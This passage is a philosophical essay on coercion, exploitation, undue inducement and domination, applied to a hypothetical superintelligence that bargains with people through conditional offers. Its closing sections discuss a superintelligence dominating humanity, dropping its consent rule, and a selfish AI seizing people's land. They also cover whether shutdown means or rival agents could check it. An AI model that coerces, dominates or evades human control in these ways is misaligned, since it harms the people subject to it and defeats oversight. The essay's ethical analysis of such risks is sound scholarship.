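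The proposer need not have caused the danger directly. Zimmerman would count it as coercion if someone took the life jacket from the boat of a man he knew couldn't swim, then charged him his life savings for a rescue when the boat capsized. He is inclined to say the same of a man who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it to the sick at an outrageous price. But if an accident destroyed everyone else's penicillin, a man who charged that price for the last of it would be exploiting his customers, not coercing them.

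Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that doesn't depend on prior judgements about rights. He argued that coercion is wrong because it makes people less free, and that the word adds nothing if we must settle everyone's rights before we can use it. Lawrence Alexander replied that a factory owner could always give his factory to the workers, so if refusing to do so counts as preventing them from having something better, every wage offer is coercive.

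Zimmerman can answer that failing to give isn't active prevention. That works for a doctor who declines to use her skills, but less well for a cure in a locked warehouse, since the lock stops patients from taking it. Whether the lock "prevents" them from having the cure or just protects the owner's property seems to depend on who has a right to the medicine. Zimmerman has similar trouble with two cases that a journal editor sent him. In one, a man steals a woman's car and will return it only if she does him a favour. In the other, the man takes back his own car, which she had stolen, and offers it to her on the same terms. Zimmerman admits he isn't sure whether the second man coerces her. Most people would probably say he doesn't, and the only obvious reason is that the car is his.

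### Wertheimer on rights and Feinberg on pressure

Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion, as Gauthier summarises it in *Just Bargains*, has two requirements. The proposal must leave the recipient no reasonable choice but to accept, and it must leave her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer. A plea bargain can meet the first requirement, because a defendant may have no sensible alternative to pleading guilty, but it fails the second if the prosecutor is entitled to bring the more serious charge.

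*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) supports this approach with two pharmacists who each charge a patient $50 for medicine he urgently needs. One runs a private shop and asks a fair price. The other works for a public service that provides the medicine free, and wants the $50 for herself. The patient faces the same choice in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist coerces him, because she owes him the medicine.

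On Joel Feinberg's account, whether a proposal is coercive depends on the pressure it puts on the recipient. The proposer must credibly threaten to cause something unwelcome, or to let it happen, and must control whether the recipient can avoid it without doing as he asks. Her choice is unfree if she dreads that outcome enough compared with what he demands. An offer can therefore be coercive, and so can a threat that would hardly trouble most people. For example, a threat to pat someone on the back could coerce a person who is terrified of it.

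Feinberg and Wertheimer disagree about whether a millionaire coerces a poor woman if he offers to pay for her child's life-saving surgery in exchange for sex. Feinberg thinks he does, even though he did nothing to make her poor. Wertheimer thinks he doesn't, because she has no right to his money and banning the offer would only leave her with fewer choices. Gauthier replies that Wertheimer just assumes she has no right to health care for her child, which shows how heavily the result of Wertheimer's test depends on which rights people are taken to have. Gauthier adds that allowing such offers may create a market that keeps the poorest desperate.

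Other writers start with the coercer. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, objects that Nozick's conditions hardly distinguish an armed robber from a bookseller who raises his prices. Anderson would look at the proposer's power, how he got it and how likely he is to use it. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, opposes coercion because it gives one person more power over another than the other has in return, and extends the objection to withholding aid.

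A focus on power is useful for judging a superintelligence because people may comply with it out of fear even when it threatens nothing. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a similar worry about prisons, where inmates may feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks. The superintelligence would have to show people that refusing is safe, perhaps by letting them refuse anonymously.

### Coercion without a violation of rights

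Wertheimer's test implies that a government doesn't coerce drunk drivers when it threatens them with a fair penalty, because the threat violates nobody's rights. Many people would say that it does coerce them. Garnett answers that the word has two senses. In the first, coercion wrongs its victim and can cancel her consent, and he thinks Wertheimer is broadly right about this sense. In the second, coercion is subjection to someone else's will, which makes a person's life go worse even if nobody has wronged her. One of his examples is a woman who tells a man who adores her that she will leave him unless he gives up his religious community. She has every right to leave, but he still comes under her control.

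Critics of the standard theory describe a medical case that they think it can't explain. An increasingly agitated patient is being held in hospital because he may harm himself. His doctor isn't permitted to medicate him by force, but she knows that the colleague who takes over from her will inject him with more sedative than he needs. She offers him a suitable dose by mouth now, and he accepts. The critics consider her offer coercive, although she acts permissibly and his consent seems valid. They conclude that coercion need only involve violating a pro tanto right, one that stronger reasons can override.

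This case is less convincing than the example of the law. The patient is certainly under coercion, since the hospital has locked him in and the colleague will overdose him. But the doctor's offer gives him a way to avoid the worst of it. If the doctor's offer were coercive, a consent-only agent could hardly offer a woman a place in a shelter, because she too would be accepting under pressure from someone else.

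A much broader use of the word goes back to the American law professor Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because an owner can exclude others and call on the state to enforce it. Matt Zwolinski replies in *Are markets coercive?* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, that the same reasoning applies to people's bodies. In a blog post of the same title, he says that on Hale's reasoning, someone who declines to donate a kidney would be coercing the dying patient who needs it. David Shimp would likewise have coerced his cousin by refusing to donate bone marrow.

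Zwolinski calls the underlying fault "baseline nihilism". Every set of rules leaves some people with fewer options than they would have under different rules. If any such difference counts as coercion, every society is equally coercive, and calling an offer coercive doesn't help us decide whether to allow it. He proposes defining coercion without reference to rights, as the restriction of someone's options by institutionally backed power, and then asking how much it matters. It matters more when the lost options are important, when few alternatives remain and when the control is direct. A reader of the blog post points out that a bandit coerces people with no institution behind him. A superintelligence could do the same, so the definition would need to cover other kinds of power.

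### Four proposals from a superintelligence

Suppose that only the agent can cure a woman's fatal disease, that curing her would cost it almost nothing, and that it has never treated anybody before. It might make her any of these proposals:

- It will cure her with no conditions.
- It will cure her if she promises to obey it for the rest of her life.
- It could have prevented the disease by giving her a vaccine but didn't, and it will now cure her if she works for it for a year.
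- It will pay her $50 for a day's work on a flood dike, at a time when she is healthy and has enough to live on.

The cure without conditions isn't coercive on any of these accounts, although she has little choice but to accept it. Pugh points out in *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* that very ill patients often have only bad options, and if that invalidated consent, many of them could never consent to life-saving treatment.

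| Account | Cure for obedience | Cure for a preventable disease, at a price | $50 for work on the dike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected baseline | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Morally required baseline | Threat if the agent owes her the cure | Threat if the agent owes her the cure | Offer |
| Subtraction baseline | Offer | Offer, unless she would have had the vaccine without the agent | Offer |
| Frankfurt | Coercive | Coercive if the price takes improper advantage of her | Not coercive |
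| Zimmerman | Exploitative but not coercive | Coercive only if the agent kept the vaccine from her | Not coercive |
| Wertheimer | Coercive if she has a right to the cure | Coercive if she has a right to the cure | Not coercive |
| Feinberg | Coercive | Probably coercive | Not coercive |
| Zwolinski | Very serious | Serious | Trivial |

Demanding obedience in exchange for a cure seems plainly coercive, yet the expected and subtraction baselines both classify it as an ordinary offer, which counts against them. Zimmerman at least condemns the proposal as exploitation, and he thinks a promise made on grossly exploitative terms is probably void. The agent would then gain no valid consent, even if Zimmerman is right to reserve the word "coercion" for other cases.

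With the preventable disease, Zimmerman's verdict depends on how the agent failed to prevent it. If the agent bought up all the vaccine, it resembles the man who cornered the market in penicillin. If it never got round to offering her the vaccine, it only failed to help. The case is harder if it deliberately held back its own vaccine so that it could sell her the cure later. Zimmerman thinks intention sometimes matters. He says that a prosecutor who brings a weak charge to frighten the defendant into a plea bargain coerces, while one who brings a serious charge because the evidence supports it does not. But both prosecutors acted, while the agent only waited. It seems wrong to excuse the agent for that reason, and Wertheimer's test avoids the problem if she has a right to the cure however she became ill.

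The reward for work on the dike is an offer because refusing leaves the woman as she was. Such rewards can still do harm. The payments that closed the village shop left every household worse off, but they weren't threats. Once both neighbours had signed, the shop would close whether or not the remaining household signed, so the agent wasn't using the closure to punish a refusal.

### The argument from owed help

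Several of these verdicts depend on whether the agent owes the woman her cure. Wertheimer gives the example of a lifeguard who charges a drowning swimmer for the rescue she already owes him. Zimmerman discusses a man who has owed a woman money for so long that she no longer expects to get it back, and who now offers to repay her if she does an unpleasant job for him. She may be glad of the proposal, even though it makes her work for money he already owes her.

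An agent devoted to beneficence could be in the same position with everyone it is able to save:

1. Anyone who can save a person's life at almost no cost, when nobody else can, ought to do it.
2. The agent can save the patient at almost no cost, and nobody else can.
3. So the agent owes her the cure.
4. If it offers the cure only on some condition, it proposes to withhold the cure if she refuses.
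5. It therefore proposes to leave her worse off than she has a right to be.
6. She has no reasonable choice but to accept.
7. So the offer is coercive.

A consent-only agent may not deceive, so it may not say it will let her die if she refuses its condition unless it means to. This answers the objection to the fourth step that a benevolent agent would surely cure her in the end, whatever it said, because its condition would then be a bluff.

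The third step is the weakest, because it moves from what the agent ought to do to what it owes this particular woman. Kant held that beneficence is an imperfect duty, which nobody has a right to compel. A lifeguard, unlike a passer-by, has committed to rescuing swimmers, and the swimmer may have gone into the water because a lifeguard was there. The agent would look more like the lifeguard if it had promised to look after people, or if hospitals had stopped training specialists because they relied on it.

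Mitchell Berman holds that coercion is wrong when the coercer threatens to do something that would itself be wrong. On this account, if it would be wrong to let the patient die, it is wrong to threaten to, whether or not she has a right to the cure. The principle has exceptions, since some people defend threatening nuclear retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. But they defend the threat as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and an agent that wants a year's work from a patient can't justify its threat that way.

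### Whether latitude survives when help is nearly free

An imperfect duty leaves people some choice about when and how much to help, partly because they have lives of their own and may sometimes spend an evening with their families instead of at a soup kitchen. An agent that can cure a patient with a moment's attention gives up nothing comparable by helping.

Scarcity is another reason to allow an agent latitude over whom it helps. An agent with 1,000 doses for 5,000 patients has to choose among them, and those who miss out can't complain as long as it chooses fairly. This reason doesn't apply if the agent can make 5,000 doses as easily as 1,000. Latitude also makes sense when many people could help. A man who needs a coin can't usually say that a particular passer-by owes it to him, because the next could give it just as well. But a patient has no one else to turn to when only the agent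 has the cure.

So the agent seems to lose its discretion over whom to help when a good is vital, almost free to provide and available from nobody else. It can still decide how to help, for instance with a pill or an injection, and how much to do for people whose basic needs are already met.

Even if a duty to help leaves no latitude, the person who needs the help may have no right to it. Someone who agrees with Bernard Gert that helping strangers is only an ideal will deny that the agent owes the patient anything. That denial is hard to accept when helping requires no sacrifice. A passer-by who let a man drown rather than throw him a nearby rope would surely wrong him, even where the law required no rescue. Shimp had a much better excuse, because McFall needed part of Shimp's body. I find the argument's third step convincing in cases like the patient's, but not for every benefit that a superintelligence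 could provide.

Helping unconditionally might still leave other people worse off. Suppose a dam would save a valley, and the agent could get the land for it only by refusing to cure landowners who won't sell. The valley's need wouldn't justify that refusal. Similarly, the lifeguard couldn't excuse her demand for a thousand dollars by giving the money to a hospital, because she would still be using one man's danger to pay for other people's care.

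### What remains for solving free-rider problems

Conditional promises are among the agent's best tools for getting groups to cooperate, but they can change behaviour only if the agent may withhold the reward. The agent therefore has less to promise when it owes people more unconditionally.

In the earlier example of ten farmers with a drainage channel, each farmer gains 0.6 by staying home. If the most the agent can give each farmer is worth G, and it owes each of them O whatever he does, it can attach conditions only to the difference, G − O. If G is 10 and O is 9, it has 1 left for each farmer, which is more than the 0.6 it needs. If O is 9.5, it has only 0.5 left, which is too little to stop the free riding, and if O equals G, it has nothing left to offer as a reward.

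The size of O depends on the theory of beneficence. On Gert's view, it would be close to zero. On the view that people owe one another an easy rescue when basic interests are at stake, O covers things such as food, safety and life-saving medicine. As the agent becomes more capable, it can offer more beyond those needs, so G − O grows. On Peter Singer's early view, the agent would also owe people relief from lesser suffering and might have little except luxuries to bargain with, though luxuries may well be enough to get a drainage channel dug.

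Some solutions need no reward from the agent. A contract that binds only if all ten farmers sign works because each farmer offers labour he doesn't owe, on the condition that the others do the same. Other conditions are part of the help itself. If a drug works only when the patient stays in bed for a week, telling her so isn't a threat to withhold anything.

The argument from owed help also applies to public projects. If a flood would drown a village and the agent could build a dike alone overnight with almost no effort, it shouldn't require the villagers to dig before it helps. Rewards are more useful for cooperation that only people can provide, such as accepting a vaccine, catching fewer fish or agreeing to sell land.

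### Conditions only on benefits beyond what is owed

The natural answer is that the agent must give people what it owes them and may attach conditions only to the rest. This explains why offering a cure in exchange for obedience is wrong and the $50 offer isn't. It also allows most of the promises that help groups cooperate, though it needs some changes.

Threatening to withdraw a benefit may be coercive if the agent has provided it for years, even if it never owed it. Zimmerman borrows an example from Daniel Lyons about a donor who has long supported a college and now threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and his cause is just, but Zimmerman thinks his threat is coercive. An agent that had supplied a town with free electricity for ten years could likewise coerce it by threatening to switch off the supply. If the town had closed its own power station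 in the meantime, losing the supply would leave it worse off than if the agent had never come.

A safer rule uses whichever baseline is most favourable to the recipient. Refusing must leave her with at least as much as the agent owes her, as much as she could reasonably expect, and as much as she would have had without the agent. Nozick's rule for choosing between baselines is similar. But every gift then raises the baseline for later offers, which may discourage the agent from giving. The agent can avoid much of this problem by saying at the start how long a gift will last, and by giving the town enough notice to build a new power station before the gift ends.

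Somebody must also decide what the agent owes. If the agent decides, it can attach conditions to more of its help by calling less of it essential. A public body could instead list what is essential before anyone knows which cure or project the agent will want to bargain over.

What the agent asks for in return also matters. Suppose it offers a healthy woman fifty extra years of life, which it does not owe her, if she will always obey it. The offer would pass Wertheimer's test, but she would spend those years under another's will, like the man who gives up his religion to keep his partner. Kiener notes that some theorists also object when a proposer has a right to do what he threatens but should not link it to his demand, as in blackmail. The agent should therefore ask only for particular acts that serve the project, such as a day's digging or a signature on a contract, and never for general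 obedience.

These limits prevent the agent from doing some good that it could have done by bargaining harder. The infectious man who turned down every payment to stay at home might have agreed if the agent had made that a condition of curing his daughter. If the agent owes her the cure, it must treat her whatever he decides. If he then goes out, his neighbours lose the 100 units of protection they would have had if he had stayed home.

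## Exploitation, undue inducement and domination

An agent that gives people everything it owes them, and attaches conditions only to extra benefits, coerces nobody. People could still object to its offers. A worker might complain that the agent paid him unfairly little, or so much that he stopped thinking about the danger of the job. A patient might wish the agent had never given her a choice. Everyone might object to living alongside something so powerful, however well it treats them.

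### Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a case from a 1661 tract by John Locke, in which the captain of a ship in distress needs an anchor. A merchant who knows the captain has no choice asks £5,000 for an anchor that would usually sell for £100. If the ship and its cargo are worth £20,000, the captain gains £15,000 by paying. Locke thought the price unjust even though both men profit.

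Alan Wertheimer pointed out how hard it is to explain what is wrong with such a deal:

1. The merchant may keep his anchor and sell the captain nothing.
2. Selling it for £5,000 is better for both men than not selling it, they both agree to the sale, and it hurts nobody else.
3. A deal that is better for everyone involved, and that they all accept, can't be morally worse than no deal.
4. So it can't be wrong to sell the anchor for £5,000.

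If the crew might drown, we can deny the first step, because the merchant then owes them an easy rescue. But the puzzle remains when nobody's life is at stake, as when an employer offers very low wages to people who have no other work.

The third step is more doubtful. A landlord doesn't have to let his spare room, but if he charges an immigrant family double because nobody else will take them, he wrongs them even though they prefer the room to the street. His right to refuse a deal doesn't entitle him to set any terms the family would prefer to no deal. Wertheimer's puzzle is still a good warning to regulators, since a ban on the £5,000 sale helps the captain only if the merchant then sells for less instead of sailing away. A benevolent agent can't use this to excuse an unfair price, because it can charge a fair one.

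It seems that an agent can exploit people for the sake of any goal, including a charitable one. According to the encyclopedia, exploiting people means using their vulnerability "for one's own benefit", which taken literally implies that an agent that wants nothing for itself can't exploit anyone. But suppose such an agent buys a strip of land from a poor farmer for 0.2, pays his richer neighbour 0.9 for an identical strip, and spends the savings on a children's hospital. The farmer has the same complaint as he would if the agent had kept the money.

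Locke's own test was whether the seller charges the going rate in that place. A merchant may ask more for corn in Dunkirk during a famine than in Ostend, where food is plentiful, but he may not raise the price for one buyer because that buyer is desperate. By this test, the agent treats the poor farmer unjustly if similar land usually sells for 0.9. The test can't be applied when the agent is the only supplier and there is no going rate. The cost of providing the thing would then be a reasonable substitute.

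Meeting people's basic needs first doesn't rule out exploitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing Karl Marx, an employer can still pay an unfair wage to someone the state would feed anyway.

### Undue inducement

A generous agent will usually avoid exploitation by paying more, but people may then object that the payment is an undue inducement. In the most common sense, this is a reward so large that it distorts a person's judgement of risk. Ethics committees often limit payments to volunteers in medical research for this reason.

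Scott Halpern and his co-authors tested the worry in 2021 with real patients. In two medical trials that were already recruiting, one on ways to quit smoking and one on getting hospital patients to walk more, they randomly varied how much money they offered people to join. The smoking trial approached 654 people and the walking trial 642.

| Trial | Agreed with no payment | Agreed for the smaller payment | Agreed for the larger payment |
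|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

If money made people ignore danger, those offered more should have been less deterred by a trial they thought risky. Halpern and his co-authors found no sign of this in either trial, and no sign that payment attracted poorer patients more than richer ones. The amount offered did not significantly affect how long people spent reading about the risks, how risky they thought the trial was, or how well they understood it.

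Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, object that the result depends on how much distortion counts as acceptable. Halpern and his co-authors set the limit at an odds ratio of 2. Suppose 40 percent of paid people join whether they think the risk is low or high, and 40 percent of unpaid people join when they think it is low. Payment would count as an undue inducement if 25 percent of unpaid people joined when they thought the risk was high, but not if 26 percent did. The objection is fair, though the results would also have met a much stricter limit. The largest odds ratio compatible with the data was 1.15. In this example, that means unpaid enrollment would fall from 40 percent at low perceived risk to about 37 percent at high perceived risk.

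The trials provide little evidence about much larger offers. Nobody received more than $500, and in The Hospitalist, Halpern himself limits the finding to "moderate incentives in low-risk trials". Ngo and colleagues think exorbitant payments might well be undue.

The nearest evidence on large sums comes from *Regulated Payments for Living Kidney Donation*, in which Halpern, Raz and colleagues (2010) asked people whether they would give up a kidney for up to $100,000. Payment made people more willing at every income level, and the report, as quoted by Penn Medicine, concludes that the answers "cast doubt on the intuitions that payments would be undue". But according to HealthDay's *Concerns About Paid Kidney Donors May Be Unfounded*, the participants were 342 rail and trolley passengers in Philadelphia answering hypothetical questions. They might have thought harder if the operation and payment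 had been real.

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered American students a real payment of either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, many of them chose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The higher payment raised the share who picked the encouraging video from 81 to 89 percent, so money affected which information people looked for.

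The students then had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and say how much money they would now want for eating them. By this measure, about a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Another way of estimating the students' true prices showed bigger losses at $30, but also bigger gains. Neither measure supported allowing the deal at $3 and forbidding it at $30.

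Ambuehl explains that a rational person would also look for more encouraging information when the pay is high, because wrongly refusing would then mean giving up more money. He adds that an offer too good for any clear-headed person to refuse can't be an undue inducement, since accepting it is no mistake. A million dollars for taking a one-in-a-million risk might be such an offer. But his participants were students, the stakes were modest, and each person could watch only one video. An agent offering a fortune for something dangerous should also show people the case against accepting and give them time to think.

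Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that payments rarely distort people's view of risk, but think that a large one can still make consent less voluntary. They describe someone who fully understands the risks, distrusts the researchers and doesn't want to take part, but can't resist the money. They suggest limiting incentives to 100 euros until there is better evidence.

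That limit seems too low for an agent with a lot of good to do, since most people who take a job for the money don't feel that their employer has overpowered them. Al and colleagues reply that research on someone's body demands a higher standard of consent than ordinary work. Their limit also doesn't count compensation for time and trouble, so the agent could still repay an infectious man for two weeks' lost wages. They propose checking whether people who received larger incentives are more likely to regret taking part or to drop out. The agent could run the same check and lower its offers if it found either.

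### Offers that are better not made

An extra option can hurt even someone who chooses wisely, though most people assume it can't because she can always ignore it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned this assumption in his essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?". In one of his examples, which *Against the Right to Die* retells, robbers have a reason to point a gun at a shop's night cashier if he can open the safe. He would then be right to open it, but he would have been better off without the combination. The economist Thomas Schelling had already noticed that, similarly, a union leader can hold out for more in wage talks if his members have forbidden him to accept a pay cut.

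David Velleman applies the idea to assisted dying. He assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so that only those who would benefit from death ask for it. Even so, he thinks a right to die would harm some of the others. At present a sick woman is alive by default, and nobody expects her to explain why. Once a doctor offers her the choice, staying alive becomes her decision, and her tired and anxious relatives may wonder why she made it. Even if they say nothing, she may feel that she has to justify herself. She might even come to prefer death to living under that suspicion, although she would have been happiest if the doctor had never offered her the choice.

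Asking someone first whether she wants the option doesn't help, because the question raises the same suspicion as the offer would. Velleman doesn't think keeping quiet is paternalistic, since the aim is to avoid harming her with the offer rather than to stop her from choosing badly.

Velleman recognises that his argument would deny help in dying to some patients who have good reason to want it. The abstract of *Against the Right to Die* suggests a compromise in which doctors may have permission to provide euthanasia but patients have no right to it. That would give doctors a great deal of discretion over who gets help. It is also unclear how many patients would feel the pressure he describes, and *‘Alive by default’* (2019) calls for more research on such burdens.

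The same problem could arise if a superintelligence offered everyone $100,000 for a kidney. A man in debt who wants to keep both kidneys could no longer tell his creditors that he has nothing left to sell. As with the village shop, the participation constraint doesn't account for this harm, because refusing the offer doesn't put him back where he was before it was made.

The agent therefore has to estimate how an offer affects people who turn it down. Suppose an offer would benefit 10 of every 100 people by 30 each and put the other 90 under pressure. If the pressure harms each of them by 1, the net benefit is 210. If it harms them by 5 each, the net harm is 150, and the agent should announce that it will never make the offer. Private offers can sometimes avoid the harm, as long as outsiders don't know who has received one, but they wouldn't protect the debtor if everyone knew that the agent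 bought kidneys.

### Domination

The last complaint is about the agent's power, not any particular offer. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, hold that being free means more than having nobody interfere with you. The philosopher Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning as it pleases and without having to respect the other's interests or opinions. A kindly master may never beat his slave or give him an unwelcome order, but on Pettit's view the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind tomorrow.

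*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this to superintelligence. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that cared about people, the goal of much writing on AI safety, would only be a kind owner, and that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects that people would fail it with a superintelligence, and would try to please it much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop any research that might really lead to superintelligence.

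A consent-only agent seems to have a good reply to the charge of domination because, unlike the kindly master, it follows a rule that gives everyone a veto over what it does to them. Pettit accepts that power is compatible with freedom when the people affected can effectively contest its use, and a veto is an unusually strong way to contest it.

Sparrow considers a similar reply, that a friendly AI might act only after asking people what they want, and answers that listening isn't enough. Citizens can live freely under a government because they can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. If an agent can drop its rule of consent whenever it likes, people's vetoes work only as long as it chooses to honour them, so they remain unfree, like a slave whose master promises to give orders only with the slave's agreement.

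The rejoinder seems correct. Domination depends on what the agent could do, so a consent-only agent powerful enough to ignore refusals dominates people just as an unrestricted one does. The rule still improves their lives in other ways. Sparrow points out that people find it hard to plan while worrying about how a superior will react, and an agent that had honoured every refusal for fifty years would give them much less to worry about.

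An agent that couldn't break its rule would raise less concern about domination. Sparrow thinks its designers would have to make it incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. He doubts they could do this to a superintelligence, and warns that fixed motives might preserve a mistaken idea of what those interests are. Outside checks look more promising, such as human control over the agent's power supply, or several agents that could stop one another. A consent-only agent could help create such checks by giving people the means to shut it down. But people would have to be sure those means would work against something much cleverer than they are, and they could hardly rely on the agent's word.

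Luck (2025) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Many religious people believe that an all-powerful God could do anything to them, yet they don't think of themselves as slaves in any sense they mind. A patient who would otherwise die might also gladly give up some freedom for a cure. But her choice doesn't settle whether her neighbours should have to live under the superintelligence's power, which they can't individually decline.

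### The orangutans

Some people hope that voluntary exchange could protect humans even among AI systems that don't especially care about them. People have grown rich by trading with others who have different skills and aims, and even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by specialising.

A commenter in an online discussion of this hope argues that voluntary interaction has been good for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans are better than people at some things, but they have no part in the human economy, and people have pushed them aside. Humans might end up in the same position among superintelligent machines.

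Orangutans lost their forests without anyone asking for their consent. If they had owned the land and loggers had needed their consent, they might have kept it. So the example shows that dealings among the strong can be voluntary while the weak have no say, not that consent fails to protect the weak. Suppose a family's work is worth 1 to a selfish AI and the field that feeds them is worth 5. As long as the AI respects their ownership, it has to offer a price they accept. If it stops doing so, it gains more by taking the field than by trading with them.

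A benevolent agent wouldn't take the field, but it would still face another problem the commenter raises, which is that people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them and can accept trades that leave them worse off. To reliably tell good trades from bad ones, an AI would have to solve much of the problem of understanding human values, which relying on voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid. A consent-only agent therefore needs a sound idea of what is good for people before it makes them an offer. Their freedom to refuse will correct some of its mistakes, but only those they notice in time.
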